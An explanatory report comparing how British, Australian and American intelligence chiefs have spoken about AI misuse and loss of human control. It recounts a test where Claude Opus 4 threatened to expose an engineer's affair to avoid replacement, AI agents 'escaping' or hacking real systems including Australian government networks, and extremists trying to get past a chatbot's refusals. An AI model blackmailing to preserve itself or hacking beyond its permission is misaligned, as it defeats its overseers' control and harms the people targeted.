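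If Metreweli meant that AI is about to start speeding up AI research, the METR estimate suggests that this has probably already begun at Anthropic. If she meant a process in which each generation of AI arrives faster than the last, the public evidence makes that plausible but doesn't show that it is close. She may know more than the public does, given MI6's contact with the labs.

The other half of her sentence, about people's ability to oversee and control AI, has some support from inside the industry. Lin recalled a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and in most runs the model threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort, so the result shows that the model was capable of such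 behaviour but does not show that it was common.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and Coxon's previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and gave a personal estimate of more than one in ten that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger, who is better placed to know about Anthropic's own preparations, also said the company did not yet have a plan to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

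## What have ASIO's Mike Burgess and the American, Canadian and New Zealand chiefs said?

Mike Burgess of ASIO has explained how spies and extremists might use AI in more detail than McCallum has, but he does not discuss AI escaping human control in his main speeches. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, made the Australian remarks closest to the British warnings.

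### How Burgess expects AI to do harm

*ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024* (Burgess, 2024) discussed spies, extremists and hackers without mentioning AI. Eight weeks later, on 24 April 2024, Burgess made AI the first subject of an address to the National Press Club, calling it "equal parts Hype, Opportunity and Threat" (Burgess, 2024). By hype he meant sales talk ("A lot of what they call AI isn't"), whereas McCallum later used the word about scare stories. Burgess presented the threat as ASIO's formal judgement, saying the agency assessed that AI would allow "a step change in adversary capability".

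Burgess said that AI would probably make radicalisation "easier and faster", but he did not explain how until ten months later. In *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, Burgess (2025) said that AI-driven algorithms would help extremist material to find "vulnerable adolescent minds". Pandith and Hess later stressed this danger from online feeds, and it is the nearest Burgess came to McCallum's idea of harm that nobody intends. Still, extremists make the material, and companies can change the feeds they run.

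Burgess also said that radicalisation could now take days or weeks, rather than the months or years it once took, and that the median age of minors when ASIO first investigated them was 15. He did not attribute either fact to AI, so neither is evidence of how much difference AI has made.

Burgess gave his most concrete example of misuse in the 2024 address. He said extremists outside Australia were already asking a commercial AI program for advice on building weapons and planning attacks, and that when it refused, they tried to get around its "ethical handbrakes". McCallum said something similar about would-be terrorists eighteen months later.

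Burgess expected AI to let foreign intelligence services run disinformation campaigns that were "more prolific, more credible and more effective". In 2025 he also mentioned deepfakes, and said the result would be less trust in institutions. In the Lowy Lecture in Sydney that November, he said that the internet incubated grievances, social media accelerated them and AI exacerbated them, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australia Is Facing Unprecedented Foreign Threats* (2025). He did not give an example of a campaign that had succeeded because of AI in either the 2024 address or the 2025 assessment.

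Burgess has said more about espionage. In the February 2024 assessment, he described a foreign team that contacted Australians on professional networking sites. One target, whom he called Ian, heard from "Sophy", who claimed to work for a company called Data 31. She offered him paid consulting work and hinted at more money for inside information. The team could send hundreds of such requests a day, but its cut-and-paste messages exposed it. At the Press Club, Burgess said that AI would probably allow much more personal approaches. This would remove one of the warning signs he had told people to look for, since a model can write each target a different, well-informed message as easily as a spy can paste the same one.

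Another reason he expected AI to increase spying was that governments would want more personal data for their own AI programmes and would try harder to steal rivals' AI technology. Once they had large datasets, AI would help them find weaknesses in people, software and critical infrastructure.

That reference to infrastructure is almost all he said about AI and sabotage. The sabotage passage of the 2025 assessment describes foreign hackers who gain access to a network and keep it for later use, but does not mention AI. In June 2026 he described state hackers who had broken into an Australian infrastructure provider's network and obtained the login details of the staff guarding it, again without saying that AI had helped. ASD was more direct in its annual cyber threat report that October, calling AI an "unprecedented" threat as foreign governments used it to hack computer networks, according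 to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026).

### The forecast to 2030

Burgess devoted the 2025 assessment to ASIO's security outlook to 2030, parts of which he had declassified. The agency's Futures Team writes such outlooks using secret intelligence, open sources and expert advice. Burgess compared the work to studying long-term changes in weather patterns instead of predicting a particular storm. He said the forecasts were usually accurate, though not always, and listed several successes, including early warnings about racist extremism and the radicalisation of young Australians. He listed no failures, so his audience could not work out a success rate.

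Australian law lets ASIO investigate seven kinds of threat: espionage, foreign interference, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, sabotage, attacks on the defence system, and serious threats to border integrity. Burgess said the first three were already "flashing red" and the next three could join them within five years. Only border integrity seemed unlikely to get worse.

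Burgess said that advances in technology were accelerating almost every trend he described, and he linked AI to espionage, foreign interference, disinformation and radicalisation. But he did not forecast what AI would be able to do by 2030, and he did not mention agents that work for long periods without supervision or models that outperform human experts. His forecast about young people assumed only that technology "continues its current trajectory". Within a year and a half of his forecast, AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests.

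In a speech on 24 June 2026, reproduced in *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026), Burgess said that Australia had already reached the conditions he had forecast for the end of the decade. If he was right, the forecast had underestimated the speed of change. He did not say whether AI was part of the reason, and mentioned it only once, as one of the tools that ASIO was "aggressively adopting".

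### Has Burgess spoken of AI outside human control?

Burgess did not mention AI acting outside human control in his Annual Threat Assessments of 2024, 2025 and 2026, or in his April 2024 Press Club address. He came closest in the address, when he said AI would save humanity or destroy it, depending on whom you asked, but he presented both as other people's extreme views. Later in the address he promised that ASIO's own processes would "always be human-led", which was a rule for his officers and not a judgement about whether AI systems in general would stay under control.

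Burgess has given other speeches. Corera, Bassi and Taylor (2025), in *ASIO’s step-up in warning frequency means we are less secure*, counted three in 2025 by early November, including a July lecture on the cost of espionage. Dougherty (2025), in *‘Everything, Everywhere, All at Once’*, reported another speech in November, on cyber sabotage. Lowy Institute's *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025), a summary of the November lecture, mentions AI only as something that makes disinformation worse. All four speeches that don't mention loss of control also came before 30 July 2026, when Anthropic began to disclose its models' break-ins. Burgess may have said more since.

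### Abigail Bradshaw and the AI "escapes"

Bradshaw told a summit in Canberra on 14 September 2026 that Australia lacked an "early warning system" for AI threats, although it had one for cyber threats, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). She also said that AI attacks could exploit the outdated technology of governments and businesses, and urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves.

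Four days later Bradshaw told a parliamentary inquiry that ASD, the agency responsible for defending Australian networks, was learning about "abnormal behaviour" and "escapes" by AI agents largely from the media and from voluntary conversations. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) took this as a reference to recent hacking incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

An early warning system could work much like one for hacking. A developer whose agent had broken out of a test would tell ASD what the agent had done, and ASD could then look for similar activity on Australian networks. The system would depend on a willingness to admit failures, as would the incident reporting that Metreweli later proposed for Britain and China. Bradshaw suggested that the government could force companies to let it test their newest models early and propose safety improvements. That goes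 further than Metreweli's later request in Doha, which relied on companies' cooperation.

Bradshaw also wanted AI companies to host models in Australia. She said ASD already had access to the most advanced models available, but only through a digital connection to the United States. Hosting would protect that access, though it would not by itself ensure that ASD learned of an accident in a laboratory in California.

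At the same hearing, Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, said that the military could not depend on technology based abroad, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". A developer's ability to shut down a dangerous system protects the public, but it is also a weakness for an army that relies on the system in a war. Australian officials would have to decide who should have that ability.

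A week after Bradshaw's evidence, the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* discussed a breach of Australian government systems connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It described the breach as perhaps the first time a frontier AI model had chosen on its own to hack a government. OpenAI was involved, according to the article's caption. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the Australian government proposed the regulator after the incident.

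### The United States, Canada and New Zealand

At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California, John Ratcliffe of the CIA replied to Metreweli's Doha speech. He called AI "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term, and said it could help with disease research and with food and water security, Gulf News reported. Ratcliffe said AI was "like any technology" and the aim was to make sure "it's being properly directed for the right things".

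This does not contradict Metreweli, who also spoke of AI's benefits, but it leaves out her main worry, which was what would happen if AI's abilities outgrew human oversight. People can direct a technology well or badly only while it follows their directions. A short reply at a conference is weak evidence of what the CIA's analysts think about that possibility.

In the same week, the National Security Agency and the AI industry warned that rapidly advancing AI could undermine the digital defences that protect online banking, sensitive government information and critical infrastructure. Gulf News attributed the American warning to the agency as a whole, not to its director.

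The Canadian and New Zealand chiefs did not discuss loss of control at Stanford in 2023, and their remarks there are too old to show what either country's agencies think now. The remarks also came from the heads of CSIS and NZSIS, not the two countries' signals agencies.

### The statements compared

| Chief | Date and venue | Misuse or loss of control | Action announced or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
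| Christopher Wray, FBI; Ken McCallum, MI5 | 17 October 2023, Stanford | Misuse | None specific to AI |
| Mike Burgess, ASIO; David Vigneault, CSIS | 17 October 2023, Stanford | Neither; adoption of technology | None specific to AI |
| Burgess | 24 April 2024, National Press Club | Misuse | Lawful access to encrypted messages |
| Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ | 2024, CYBERUK | Misuse | Engagement with China on AI safety |
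| Burgess | 19 February 2025, threat assessment | Misuse | A response to radicalisation from the whole of society |
| McCallum | 16 October 2025, threat update | Both | Work on future risks from autonomous AI |
| Blaise Metreweli, MI6 | 15 December 2025, first public speech | Misuse | Use of AI to support MI6 staff |
| Keast-Butler | 27 May 2026, Bletchley Park | Misuse; also noted growing autonomy | National cyber defence using AI agents |
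| Burgess | 24 June 2026, threat assessment | Neither | Faster adoption of AI by ASIO |
| Abigail Bradshaw, ASD | 14 and 18 September 2026, Canberra | Both | Early warning system; early testing of models |
| McCallum | 13 October 2026, threat update | Both | AI Threat Assessment Centre |
| Metreweli | 5 December 2026, Doha Forum | Both | Testing before release; hotlines with China |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA | 5 December 2026, Reagan National Defense Forum | Neither | "Properly directed" AI |

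Each agency's remit is one possible explanation for these differences, though the speeches cannot confirm this or any other. Burgess defined politically motivated violence as a violent act or threat meant to achieve a political objective, and the promotion of communal violence as activity directed at inciting it. Neither definition fits an AI agent that damages a network while trying to finish a task. ASD, by contrast, has to deal with a network intruder whether or not a person sent it. But MI5 is a domestic security service like ASIO, and McCallum still raised the danger.

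Events may also have limited what the chiefs had time to discuss. Burgess gave his 2026 assessment six months after gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach, and he spent much of it on terrorism. Lack of technical knowledge is a less likely reason for his silence, because he has worked in codebreaking and cyber security.

National politics could explain some of the contrast between Ratcliffe and Metreweli. Ratcliffe used the president's preferred name for AI and stressed its promise, while Metreweli spoke the same week her prime minister warned about AI outrunning human control. In Australia, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said on the day of Bradshaw's summit speech that he did not favour "leaving it to the companies" or to the superpowers. Bradshaw's call for compulsory early access fits that position.

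Britain's AI Security Institute may have made it easier for British chiefs to discuss loss of control, because they could draw on government tests of how models behave. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, but in September 2026 an official was still describing how it had hired Australians back from Silicon Valley. But a lack of evidence from government tests can also prompt a chief to speak. Bradshaw brought up the escapes because ASD was hearing about them second-hand.
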